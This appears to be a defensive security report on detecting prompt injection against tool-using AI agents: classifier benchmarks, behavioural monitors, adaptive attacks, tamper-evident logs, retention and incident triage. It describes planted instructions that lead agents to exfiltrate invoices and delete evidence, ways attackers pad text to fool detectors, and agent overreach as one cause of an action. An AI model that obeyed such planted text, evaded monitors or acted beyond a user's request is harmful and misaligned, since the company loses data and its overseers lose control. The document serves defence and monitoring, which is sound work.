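Vendors usually test injection classifiers on collections of prompts, but an agent's classifier has to read tool outputs, such as lists of transactions and calendar entries. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen classifiers on these outputs. Two benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench (simulated customer service for a shop and an airline), supply the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model, producing 1,872 outputs certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attack text in the data, ran the calls again, and labelled every output that changed as injected.

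At their default settings, the classifiers flagged between 0 and 93 percent of the harmless outputs. One of them, PIGuard, gave its highest possible score to a tool's reply containing only "Password updated." An agent reads several outputs during a task, so these errors add up. PIGuard flagged 30 percent of AgentDojo's harmless outputs, but 60 percent of the tasks had at least one flagged output.

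To compare the classifiers fairly, Liu set each one's threshold so that it flagged 1 percent of the harmless texts in each test. The table shows the share of injections that six of the classifiers caught at those thresholds. BIPIA is an older benchmark with attacks inserted in emails, tables and answers about code.

| Classifier | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
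| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M), from Meta | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |

A company that chose by BIPIA score would have picked PIGuard and missed nearly every attack in AgentDojo. PIGuard scored well on BIPIA because its published training data includes 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. The same data contains 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short, standalone prompts. Inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52 percent of the attacks it had trained on and 56 percent of the ones it hadn't, so training on an attack's wording didn't help when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. Horizon-Labs trained on instructions planted in documents and tool responses, and Liu found none of the test attacks in the five training sources that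 he checked.

Classifiers that often flagged harmless outputs on one agent benchmark tended to do so on the other, but their detection rankings on the two benchmarks had no statistically significant relationship. A SOC can therefore learn something from a public test about how often a classifier will raise false alarms, but much less about what it will catch.

The false alarm rate also depends on how the input is labelled. Sheltron accepts a label for the type of text it receives. When Liu labelled τ-bench's outputs as tool results instead of "other", Sheltron's false positive rate fell from 86 to 4 percent. A team that installs a classifier carelessly could blame the model for false alarms caused by the team's own settings.

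These tests are too small to establish the rates a SOC needs. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 1,872 harmless outputs at its default threshold. By a common rule of thumb, an error that never occurs in *n* independent trials could still have a true rate as high as 3/*n*, or 0.16 percent here. At that rate, 100,000 calls a day would produce 160 false alarms. Showing that the false-positive rate is below 0.01 percent would require testing about 30,000 harmless outputs with none flagged.

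### Harmless text about security

Security teams write and receive a lot of text that resembles an attack. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested seven detectors on injections, ordinary text, and harmless prompts about topics such as security and system prompts. The best model they trained had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.988 on the benchmark's standard test. But it also flagged 31 percent of 872 harmless prompts on these topics that they had taken from public collections.

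Raising the threshold didn't solve this, because the model gave many harmless prompts high injection scores. In one training run, about a third of the harmless security prompts scored at least 0.9. Extra training helped only with prompts similar to the new examples. After Shire and Kim added 419 harmless examples written for this training, the false alarm rate on similar handwritten prompts fell from 48 percent to 0.1 percent, but on the public prompts it stayed at 31 percent. A supplier's claim to have fixed its false alarms therefore needs checking on the company's own mail.

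Shire and Kim also tested a simple keyword matcher. It caught only 3.5 percent of injections in the standard test but flagged 23 percent of the harmless security prompts. Its patterns differed from those in Splunk's phrase search, but the result suggests that such a search will mostly find people discussing attacks.

Even the best model's alerts were unreliable when attacks were rare. Its precision, the share of alerts that were correct, fell from 89 percent when one text in ten was an injection to 7 percent when one in 1,000 was. At 5 in 100,000, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.4 percent.

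Some companies use a general language model as the classifier and ask it whether a text contains an injection. Its accuracy then depends heavily on how the question is worded. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports a test of four wordings with the same model. The share of indirect injections caught ranged from 11 percent, with a false positive rate of 1.4 percent, to 93 percent, with a false positive rate of 18.9 percent. The classifier therefore needs to be retested whenever the wording changes.

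### TraceAegis

Behavioural detectors look at what an agent does, as a baseline rule does, and can consider a whole run at once. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, built one that learns from records of normal runs. It needs only each tool's input and output and the order of the calls, so a gateway can supply its data. It works in four steps:

1. It arranges the tools in levels according to which ones normally come first. Tools that appear in either order share a level.
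2. It splits each run into short sequences. For an agent that directs patients to hospital departments, one sequence might look up the symptoms, recommend a department and fetch that department's checklist.
3. A language model combines similar sequences into a rule with conditions, for example that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.
4. When a new run arrives, TraceAegis checks whether its sequences have appeared before and then whether the conditions hold. It flags the run if either check fails.

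The researchers tested it on two simulated agents, the hospital agent and one that files purchase requests. For each agent they generated 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs had unfamiliar sequences of calls. The other half had a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as a referral to psychiatry for back pain. Some of the abnormal runs began with an improper request from the user, so the results cover more than the detection of planted instructions.

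With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, TraceAegis caught 96 percent of the hospital agent's abnormal runs, and 97 percent of the runs it flagged were abnormal. For the purchasing agent, both figures were 93 percent. DeepSeek-V3 without TraceAegis caught 78 percent of the hospital agent's abnormal runs and 76 percent of the purchasing agent's. When TraceAegis used the smaller Gemma 3, only 72 percent of the runs it flagged for the hospital agent were abnormal, and 77 percent for the purchasing agent.

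The published figures imply that the test sets contained equal numbers of normal and abnormal runs, and that TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the hospital agent's normal runs and 7 percent of the purchasing agent's. If only one run in 1,000 were abnormal, its precision (the share of flagged runs that are actually abnormal) would fall to about 3 percent for the hospital agent and 1 percent for the purchasing agent.

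Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis on an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities at a technology company. The company's testers created 140 abnormal sequences in a controlled environment, and TraceAegis flagged 132. The paper reports this as 94.3 percent accuracy, but it is a true-positive rate. Without a count of false alarms, a SOC can't tell how much work the system would create.

All three agents follow a fairly fixed workflow. On a general office assistant, TraceAegis would probably raise more false alarms, as baseline rules do.

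### Rare attacks and unfamiliar tools

TraceAegis's balanced test is typical. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examines eleven evaluations of this kind of detector. Where a test set contained both harmless and abnormal samples, attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 percent of it, and no evaluation varied that share.

One of several detectors trained on AgentDrift, a benchmark of synthetic runs, was a simple statistical model that used the tools called and features such as the length of the run. It ranked an attacked run above a harmless one 88 percent of the time. If 2 percent of runs were attacked, however, only 7.6 percent of its alerts would be correct, and if one in 1,000 were attacked, only 0.4 percent would be.

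Precision also depended heavily on the kind of harmless run. At the 2 percent attack rate, it was 11.7 percent when all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9 percent when all were chosen to be hard to tell from attacks. A published precision figure therefore means little unless the paper describes the harmless data.

The model's false positive rate also rose, from 19 to 66 percent, when Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools it had learned. A company could see a similar jump as soon as it gives its agents a new set of tools. None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo, even though the same designs worked there when trained on AgentDojo's own runs.

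Meta's AlignmentCheck, which needs no training on a company's runs, uses a language model to judge whether an agent's latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. The model receives the user's request and the agent's actions but not the tool outputs, so it is never exposed to the text planted in them. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, AlignmentCheck flagged 88 percent of hijacked AgentDojo runs and 4 percent of harmless ones. On AgentDrift, however, the same model and question flagged 31 percent of harmless runs.

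The table applies the precision formula to several of these results, assuming one attack per 1,000 items. An item is one tool output for Horizon-Labs and a whole run for the others.

| Detector | Test | Attacks caught | Harmless items flagged | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | AgentDojo | 82% | 1% | 7.6% |
| TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 | Hospital agent | 96% | 3% | 2.8% |
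| TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 | Purchasing agent | 93% | 7% | 1.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88% | 4% | 2.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87% | 31% | 0.3% |
| Statistical model | AgentDrift | 77% | 19% | 0.4% |

Even in the best row, analysts would see about 12 false alarms for every real attack, so none of these detectors should open a case by itself.

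### When combining signals helps

A security operations center can cut false alarms by alerting only when two signals both flag a call. Suppose each signal catches 90 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of legitimate calls. If their errors are independent, both will wrongly flag 0.01 percent of legitimate calls, or about 10 a day out of 100,000. With 5 attacks a day, the pair catches about 4 (81 percent), so about 29 percent of alerts are for real attacks.

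The errors may not be independent, though. The general formula is:

P(both fire | harmless) = P(first fires | harmless) × P(second fires | first fired, harmless)

If 50 percent of the first signal's false alarms also set off the second, instead of 1 percent, the pair raises about 500 false alarms a day, and its precision is below 1 percent.

Two text classifiers are likely to make many of the same errors. In Shire and Kim's tests, all three models they trained flagged large shares of the harmless security prompts, as did the keyword matcher. A classifier should share fewer false alarms with a rule about where data goes, because a newsletter about prompt injection may trigger the classifier but won't usually make an agent email invoices to a stranger. Two behavioural rules can also raise false alarms on the same event. An end-of-quarter request that triggers a baseline rule might also trigger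 a rule that flags tool arguments the agent hasn't used before.

A team that alerts when either signal fires will catch more attacks but also get more false alarms. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that browse the web, found that a combination of text detectors caught more injections than single detectors, with a false positive rate close to the sum of their individual rates. The detectors tended to flag different harmless texts, so requiring two of them to agree might work well for this set, though it would miss more attacks.

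The SOC can check its own records for overlap by taking a month of false alarms from one signal and counting how many the other signal also flagged. It should also run test attacks and count how many get past both signals, because an email that reads like ordinary business correspondence, as EchoLeak's did, could get past every text classifier.

### Attackers who adapt

The classifier tests above used fixed attack texts, but a real attacker can revise a text until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using attacks adapted to each defence. The attacks got past all twelve, with success rates above 90 percent against most, although the original papers for most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

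Liu therefore treats his detection rates as upper limits. The false-positive rates don't have this problem, because they are measured on ordinary work that no attacker controls.

Behavioural detectors can be fragile too. Abbasi and colleagues trained a statistical model, which learned that tool outputs in attacked runs were usually short. When they added 1,200 characters to each planted text, the share of attacks the model caught fell from 77 to 3 percent. They didn't test whether the agent would still follow the longer text, but an attacker could easily test this.

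### Injections on the public web

To calculate precision, a company needs to know how often its agents meet attacks, and the public evidence on this is thin. In April 2026, Google published a study of injections on web pages. It used Common Crawl, an archive that stores 2 to 3 billion pages each month, and narrowed them down in three stages:

1. A text search picked out pages with well-known phrases, such as "if you are an AI".
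2. Google's Gemini model judged the intent of the suspicious text and whether it belonged with the rest of the page.
3. People reviewed the results.

Most of the first matches were harmless, and many came from research papers and articles about prompt injection. This is the problem Shire and Kim measured, but at web scale.

The remaining injections were mainly pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, guidance for AI summaries, and efforts to keep AI agents away. A small number tried to steal data. Others told the agent to delete the files on the user's machine, though Google thought the example it published was unlikely to succeed. The malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute number, so the increase could be 32 cases or 3,200.

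Even an exact count of malicious web pages would not show how often a company's agents read malicious content. An agent doesn't choose pages at random, and it may read one page a thousand times and never read most others. Much of what business agents read is email, internal documents and tool descriptions, none of which Google searched. Common Crawl also skips pages behind a login and leaves out most social media. An attacker who wants one company's invoices has no reason to publish the malicious instruction on the open web.

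The two rates also measure different things. Google counted planted text, whether or not any agent obeyed it, while the base rate in the precision formula is the share of actions that are injected. Pages that tell agents to talk like a pirate could be common without ever leading to a harmful tool call.

A company can't easily measure its own rate of injected calls. If 5 calls in 100,000 are injected, reviewing 20,000 random calls would turn up one on average, and the reviewer would have to recognise it. The company would do better to calculate precision for a range of rates and choose a rule that stays manageable across all of them.

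### Should alerts rest on text or on actions?

There is a strong case against relying on classifiers, because an attacker can keep rewording the text until it gets past them. The attacker has less control over the action, since stealing invoices still requires the agent to read them and send them somewhere. Gavish (2026), of Google's AI security team, writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that nobody can solve indirect injection once and move on. David C advises assuming that the weakness will remain. Both positions imply that a SOC should watch what agents do.

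Action-based alerts can also raise false alarms, as AlignmentCheck did on AgentDrift, and they come late, often as the data leaves. A classifier can flag a planted email before the agent acts, and it identifies the email for the investigator. Most of the injections Google found were crude, the kind classifiers detect best. Liu recommends using a classifier as a filter alongside other defences, and found four classifiers that caught more than half of the injections on both agent benchmarks with few false alarms.

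The two positions are compatible if a classifier's verdict changes an alert's priority without deciding whether there is an alert. Suppose 1 percent of the alerts from an action rule are real. A classifier that catches 70 percent of injections and flags 1 percent of harmless text then checks what the agent had read. If its errors are independent of the rule's, an alert with a flag has a 41 percent chance of being real:

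(0.01 × 0.70) / (0.01 × 0.70 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 41%

An analyst should open that alert first. Without a flag, the chance of a real attack falls to 0.3 percent, but the classifier misses 30 percent of real attacks, and that share grows if attackers learn to avoid it. The lack of a flag is therefore a poor reason to suppress an alert about a payment or an outgoing file.

### What laboratory tests leave out

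None of these studies measured a detector over weeks of work in a SOC, where several things differ from a benchmark.

Researchers running a benchmark know which runs are attacks, but an analyst in a security operations center (SOC) has to work that out. An analyst who has closed 200 false alarms in a day may also close the alert for a real attack, and the company could then lose data such as invoices even though the detector flagged it.

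Benchmarks also provide complete records, but a company's logs may have gaps. A sequence rule can't raise an alert if the record of the untrusted email is missing.

Benchmarks also count detections differently from a SOC. If a supplier's malicious newsletter reaches forty mailboxes and forty agents act on it, a benchmark would count forty detections, but the SOC has one incident. It needs its SIEM to group the alerts by the newsletter's hash so that analysts don't investigate each one separately. The same grouping reduces the work when a harmless newsletter sets off forty false alarms.

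A company can fill part of this gap by running a new rule for a month before it sends alerts to anyone. In the example at the start, that month would contain 3 million calls. The rule with an FPR of 1 percent would flag about 30,000 of them, nearly all wrongly, so the team could estimate the FPR by dividing flagged calls by total calls. The rule with an FPR of 0.01 percent would flag about 435, 135 of them correctly, and the team would have to read the flagged calls to separate the real detections from the false alarms.

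To find the attacks that a rule misses, which a silent run can't reveal, the team has to plant harmless test instructions in its own mailboxes, documents and tool descriptions, and count how many of the resulting actions raise an alert. Someone who knows the rules and is trying to get past them should write those instructions, because a test with well-known phrases would make detection look better than it is, as a public benchmark does.

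## How are the records protected, and how long should they be kept?

An attacker who can plant an instruction to steal invoices can also plant one to delete the evidence. The calendar attack in *AgentSentry*, for example, included an order to delete the forwarded message from the sent mail. If an agent can edit its own log, an investigator can't rely on the log of any run in which the agent followed an attacker's instructions.

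The Five Eyes guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners therefore recommends isolating agents in enclaves, closed-off parts of a system, "with no write access to logs". The harness can still log the agent's actions by sending each record to a collector on another machine, using credentials that the agent's tools can't reach. The collector accepts new records but has no command for changing or deleting old ones.

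An agent that can run code on the harness's machine might still stop the records or send false ones. If the harness numbers its records and sends a short signal every minute, the collector can raise an alert when a number is missing or the signal stops. This doesn't help against an attacker who controls the harness completely, because they can number false records correctly.

The agencies also want a person to review every request to delete logs before it takes effect. In their example of the patching agent, the security patch would have gone ahead while the request to "clean up the firewall logs" waited for someone to ask why a patch needed it. The same review should cover requests to switch off logging or shorten a retention period. It should also apply when an agent works in an administrator's session, since the agent can then delete logs with the administrator's permissions.

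### A hash chain in three records

Keeping the agent away from the log doesn't protect it from a dishonest administrator or an intruder who reaches the log store. A hash chain makes their changes detectable by including in each record the hash of the one before. If rᵢ is the content of record *i*, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of text, the hash of the record is:

hᵢ = H(rᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

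Three calls from the invoice run would form this chain, with invented and shortened hashes:

| Record | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_vendor`, Alder Paper | 0000 | 3fa1 |
| 2 | `list_invoices`, limit 30 | 3fa1 | 9c47 |
| 3 | `enrich`, 30 invoices attached | 9c47 | e20b |

Suppose an intruder wants the theft to look smaller:

1. The intruder changes the limit in record 2 from 30 to 1. Anyone who recalculates that record's hash now gets 51d8, which doesn't match the stored 9c47.
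2. The intruder replaces the stored hash with 51d8. Record 2 now passes the check, but record 3 still gives 9c47 as the previous hash.
3. The intruder corrects record 3 as well, which changes its own hash from e20b to 77f0. No later record depends on it, so the whole chain is consistent again.

The forgery works unless someone has kept the hash e20b where the intruder can't change it. The same is true if the intruder deletes record 3, because records 1 and 2 still form a valid chain. A company should therefore copy the latest hash every few minutes to a system that a different team runs.

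Microsoft's *Audit Logging & Compliance*, a tutorial for the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, signs each record with an HMAC, a code calculated from the record and a secret key. An intruder without the key can't forge a valid signature. But in the tutorial's example, the logging program holds the key, so anyone who takes over that program can sign a forged chain of records, and a separate signing service would be safer.

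The toolkit also builds a Merkle tree by hashing the records' hashes in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, and so on until a single root hash remains. The company can give the root to an outside auditor and later prove that a particular record was in the log by supplying that record and, for a log of 100,000 records, about 17 other hashes. The auditor doesn't need to see anyone else's data.

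Hashes reveal when log entries have been removed or reordered, but they don't prevent it. The tutorial therefore overstates the protection when it calls for a "tamper-proof" log and claims that nobody can remove or reorder its entries. The sample code is also worth reading before copying, because the PostgreSQL example doesn't store the previous hash and its integrity check is a placeholder that always reports success.

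Even a sound chain shows only that the records haven't changed since they were added, not that they were complete or true when they were added. The Copilot records that lacked a file's name would have passed every check. So would the supplier's "validated" reply in the invoice run, because the harness logged exactly what the hostile server sent.

### Write-once storage and a second log

Write-once storage prevents changes to the logs, whereas a hash chain only detects them. For logs that a company needs as evidence, AWS recommends its S3 storage service with Object Lock set to compliance mode. Nobody, including the account's owner, can then overwrite or delete a stored object before its retention period ends, except by closing the whole account. The archive therefore belongs in a separate account that nobody uses for daily work.

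Records are still exposed while they wait to enter the store. If the collector sends a batch every hour, an intruder has up to an hour to change the newest records. The lock also preserves mistakes, such as a password that an agent accidentally copied into its log, until it expires. A team should therefore test its filters with a lock of a few days before choosing one of several years.

Neither method helps if the harness never wrote a record or wrote a false one. To detect either problem, the company needs a second log from a system that the agent and its harness don't control, such as a gateway or the target database. The Five Eyes agencies recommend using several independent monitoring systems and comparing agents' reports with system logs. AWS suggests CloudTrail as a complementary log for agents that call AWS services. If the gateway recorded 100,000 tool calls yesterday and the harness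 recorded 99,998, someone should investigate the two missing records.

| What goes wrong | Hash chain | Write-once storage | Second log |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder edits a stored record | Detects it, if the latest hash is safe elsewhere | Prevents it | Detects it, if both logs have that field |
| An intruder deletes the newest records | Detects it, if the latest hash is safe elsewhere | Prevents it | Detects it |
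| The harness omits a tool call | No help | No help | Detects it, if the call passed through the second system |
| The harness logs false arguments | No help | No help | Detects it, if the second system logs arguments |

The two logs also need different administrators. If one account can change both, a single stolen password is enough to make them agree.

### Full text, redacted text or hashes

Replaying a run requires the full text of its prompts and documents, which can also contain personal data, passwords or access keys. Copying all of it to the SIEM lets every analyst, and perhaps an outside contractor, search it. The Five Eyes guidance warns that agent systems attract attackers because they gather prompts, company data and keys in one place. A log of every prompt can attract attackers for the same reason.

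AWS recommends using a filter to redact personal information before the record reaches storage. It calls this the only reliable point for redaction, with some justification, because a SIEM's records soon spread to backups and exports. But nobody can undo the redaction later. An investigator looking into Alder Paper's new bank details has to know whether the account number came from the vendor database or from the email, and can't tell if the filter has replaced every account number with `[ACCOUNT]`.

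A better filter replaces each value with its own stand-in, so that the same number always becomes, for example, `ACCOUNT-A17`. The filter should calculate the stand-in with a secret key, because someone could compute the plain hash of all 100 million possible eight-digit account numbers within minutes. Filters also miss things. CoSnitch encoded the stolen email before sending it, and a filter that looks for passwords probably wouldn't recognise an encoded one.

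The other option is to send the SIEM only the record's fields and content hashes and keep the full text in a separate encrypted store. Analysts can open a run's text only for a named case and with a second person's approval, and the store logs each access. The table compares the three arrangements.

| Question | Full text in the SIEM | Redacted text in the SIEM | Hashes in the SIEM, text locked away |
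|---|---|---|---|
| Which runs read this exact email? | Yes | Yes, if the filter hashed the original first | Yes |
| Which runs read a reworded copy? | Yes, by searching for phrases | Usually | Only by searching the locked store |
| What did the planted instruction ask for? | Yes | Usually | After approval |
| Which account numbers left the company? | Yes | No, though stand-ins can be matched | After approval |
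| Would the agent act the same way without the email? | Yes, by replay | Unreliable, because the text has changed | After approval, by replay |
| Did the tool's description change? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Locking the text away suits most companies best. The sequence and change rules mainly need labels, destinations and hashes. A classifier can read the text in the harness before it goes into the locked store and send only its result to the SIEM. To find reworded emails, a program can search the locked text and return a list of trace IDs without showing anyone the contents. The drawback is delay, since an analyst who gets an alert at three in the morning has to wake a second person to read the prompt.

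This arrangement also eases the conflict between write-once storage and the duty to delete personal data. If the company encrypts each run's text with a separate key, it can destroy that key to make the text unreadable while the stored file stays in place. The hash chain still passes its checks if it covers the encrypted text. The company should confirm that its data-protection regulator accepts this as deletion.

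Microsoft 365 Copilot already stores audit records separately from the text of prompts and responses. The audit record contains message IDs, while Microsoft's *Apply retention policies to Copilot prompts and responses* explains that the text goes into Exchange Online mailboxes as compliance copies, partly in hidden folders, with their own retention policies. Microsoft's *Separate Retention policies for Copilots and AI Apps* (February 2026) announced separate policies for this text that allow companies to delete it sooner. If a company deletes the text after 30 days but keeps audit records for 180, the message IDs will refer to deleted text for the last 150 days.

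### Storage for 100,000 tool calls a day

Cost is the usual argument against keeping full text, and it depends mostly on how the harness stores the prompts. For example, the company with 5,000 runs a day and 20 tool calls per run might start each run with 20 KB of instructions, tool descriptions and user request, then add 4 KB with each call.

Every new prompt repeats the previous one. If a run has *n* tool calls, a starting prompt of *b* and an addition of *d* per call, a harness that saves each prompt in full stores:

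(n + 1)·b + d·n(n + 1)/2 = 21 × 20 + 4 × 210 = 1,260 KB

A harness that saves each item once, and lists the items in each prompt by hash, stores only:

b + n·d = 20 + 20 × 4 = 100 KB

At 5,000 runs a day, saving full prompts takes 6.3 GB a day, or 2.3 TB a year. Saving each item once takes 0.5 GB a day, or 183 GB a year. The gap widens with longer runs. At 200 tool calls, full prompts would take 84 MB per run if the harness never shortened them, while saving each item once would take 0.8 MB. The Five Eyes agencies say that agent logs are often large and repetitive, and recommend storage-efficient methods that don't lose critical information. Saving each item once is one such method, and it discards no text.

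The record fields and hashes take up much less space, 0.1 GB a day at 1 KB per tool call. Original files can take up more space than everything else combined. If one run in ten opens a 2 MB PDF and the harness keeps a copy, that adds 1 GB a day.

### Tiered retention

Under tiered retention, a company keeps different records for different lengths of time. AWS suggests 7 to 14 days for debug logs, 30 to 90 days for the operational logs that support investigations, and one to seven years for compliance logs. Developers often record prompts only for debugging, so a company that treats them as debug logs out of habit could delete its best evidence of an injection within two weeks.

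Ninety days can be too short as well. In the agencies' procurement scenario, the vendor's complaint could arrive months after the payment. A reasonable plan for the example company, leaving out the PDFs, would be:

| Where | What | How long | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIEM | Record fields and hashes | 90 days | 9 GB |
| Write-once archive | The same fields and hashes | 1 year | 37 GB |
| Locked store | Full text, each item once | 184 days | 92 GB |

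The total is about 138 GB before backups, which would fit on a laptop. For a company of this size, privacy and the SIEM's charges for incoming data are better reasons to delete records than disk costs.

The company should keep some records longer than their tier's usual retention period. An agent may act on a saved memory a year after reading the untrusted page it came from, so the company should keep the records of the run that created a memory entry for as long as the entry exists. It should also keep the approved text of each tool description while the tool is in use. When an analyst opens a case, the system should suspend deletion of records for every run involved.

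Cloud suppliers' default retention periods apply unless the customer changes them. Microsoft keeps most audit records, including Copilot's, for 180 days. It keeps records from Exchange, SharePoint, OneDrive and Entra for one year if the user has an E5 licence (its top business tier) or certain add-ons. After 200 days, a company might therefore still have the record of an email that left an employee's mailbox, but not of the Copilot conversation that produced it. For AI applications from other suppliers, Microsoft charges for audit logging by volume and also keeps the records for 180 days.

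A company can set its own retention periods, from 7 days to 10 years. To keep a record beyond 180 days, the user whose activity produced it must have an E5 licence or one of the add-ons, and keeping it beyond a year requires a further add-on. An agent that signs in under its own account may have no such licence or add-on, so its records would presumably expire before those of licensed users.

According to Microsoft, a record's retention period is set when it enters the log, and later policy changes don't alter it. An intruder who shortens the period to seven days therefore can't erase older records, although new ones will expire after a week. Investigators can't extend the period for existing records either, so if it is 180 days and they discover a theft on day 170, they have ten days to export the evidence.

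### The EU AI Act

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12* page). The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification. These include the start and end of each use and the people who checked the results.

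Two further articles require organisations to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, applies to providers, broadly the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. The European Commission's *Article 26* page covers deployers, the organisations that use the system. When a supplier hosts an agent for a customer, each may control part of the log, so their contract should set out who keeps which logs.

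Other laws, especially data-protection law, can change the six-month minimum. The German privacy blog datenschutz notizen treats the minimum as a baseline for a company's retention schedule. A company still needs a reason to keep personal data longer, because the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, allows it to keep such data only as long as the purpose requires.

Most agents are not high-risk systems under the Act. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that classification depends on what people will use an agent for, including uses the provider can reasonably foresee. Annex III lists the main high-risk fields, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. An agent that checks suppliers' invoices would normally fall outside these fields, while one that screens job applicants' CVs would probably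 be high-risk. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that even a system in a listed field isn't automatically high-risk.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that a provider can't avoid the high-risk category just by banning high-risk uses in its terms of service if its own materials indicate that such a use is feasible and foreseeable. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) extends to agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose, so it may also affect companies that divide such work among several agents.

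None of these logging duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The Annex III date had been 2 August 2026. A system already on the market by its compliance date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

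A log that complies with these articles may still be of little use to an investigator. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that the Act doesn't specify a log for an agent's session. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) adds that a record can satisfy the logging duty and still fail to support the human oversight that Article 14 requires. A log containing only the time and name of each tool call might pass as automatic recording, but it wouldn't show whether Dana or a supplier's email had caused a payment.

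A company that runs a high-risk agent in Microsoft 365 shouldn't rely on the default retention period of 180 days, which is one to four days shorter than six calendar months. Microsoft's nine-month option is long enough.

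## What should happen after an alert, and can an AI system do the triage?

An analyst who opens an alert has to find out what the agent did, why it did it and whether the damage is still spreading. Suppose the alert for the stolen invoices reaches the SOC at 14:06, a minute after the agent sent them. The investigation has seven steps:

1. Preserve the trace.
2. Identify the action and its effect.
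3. Find the content that could have caused it.
4. Establish whether anyone authorised it.
5. Search for other agents that read the same content.
6. Contain the attack.
7. Recover.

This order suits a run that has ended. If the agent is still working, the analyst should suspend it first. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends cutting off an agent's credentials and outside connections before anyone knows the cause, because this works no matter where the attacker's instruction is hidden. Suspending the agent is better than shutting it down because the context may exist only in the harness's memory, and a shutdown would erase it.

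### From the trace to the content

*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends preserving the logs, the conversation, the documents the agent retrieved and a snapshot of its memory. *Compositional Threat Analysis* adds hashes of everything that shapes the agent's behaviour, including the model, startup prompts, plugins, tool schemas and search indexes. For the invoice run, the altered tool description is the most urgent item to preserve, because the supplier can change it back at any time.

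The next two steps follow the three-stage playbook for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Azure AI that Microsoft published in June 2026. Investigators first establish the scope, meaning who used the AI system, when, and which service was involved. They then add context by listing what the system accessed and comparing that with its expected behaviour. Finally, they weigh signals such as a detected injection. In the invoice run, the scope is Dana and the invoice agent at 14:05, the context is thirty invoices and an outside server, and the signal is the changed hash. This order is sensible because an analyst can learn little from a classifier's flag without knowing what the agent did next.

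TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem* describes how investigators use the files and emails that Copilot referenced to estimate the "blast radius", the data an incident may have exposed. More than 50 Copilot events from one user in an hour are worth checking, although heavy users and automated workflows also reach that number. If a model's response contains a password or key, investigators check whether anyone listed keys or changed a deployment within an hour. They should replace the exposed credential whether or not they find such activity.

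For custom agents, the playbook includes queries that list the active agents and those connected to MCP tools. Investigators then check what data each agent is allowed to access and whether it used that access as expected. The whole workflow depends on four Microsoft products (Purview, Defender for Cloud Apps, Defender XDR and Sentinel), which an administrator has to set up before the incident.

Finding the content can be harder, as the biased news summary in Microsoft's guide of March 2026 shows. The finance analyst used an AI summariser that the company had never approved. The guide responds in five steps:

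1. Find out which AI tools employees use and which sensitive files they touch.
2. Monitor prompts and filter hidden text out of them.
3. Restrict which tools and devices can reach internal data.
4. Investigate by matching AI activity with outside links and file access, then block the tool or change its permissions.
5. Keep a list of approved tools, and train employees to question what AI tools tell them.

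If no log captured the summariser's prompt, the investigator can still recover the planted instruction from the full URL in the email that delivered the link.

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether its audit logs contain prompts. The March guide says Purview's audit logs provide a detailed trail of prompts and documents, and another Microsoft page lists prompt content among the audit log's metadata. The June playbook says the audit logs don't hold the full text. A SOC should run a test conversation and check which of its systems contains the text.

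### Four causes of the same action

Once the analyst has the action and the content, replaying the run and comparing the action with the user's request can help establish whether the user authorized it. The same invoice theft could have four causes, each of which leaves different evidence.

| Cause | Tool call in the harness's log | User's request | Replay without the outside instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
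| Injected instruction | Yes | Doesn't cover the action | The action mostly disappears |
| Malicious user | Yes | Asks for the action | The action remains |
| Stolen agent credentials | No | None | There is no run to replay |
| The agent's own overreach | Yes | Doesn't cover the action | The action remains |

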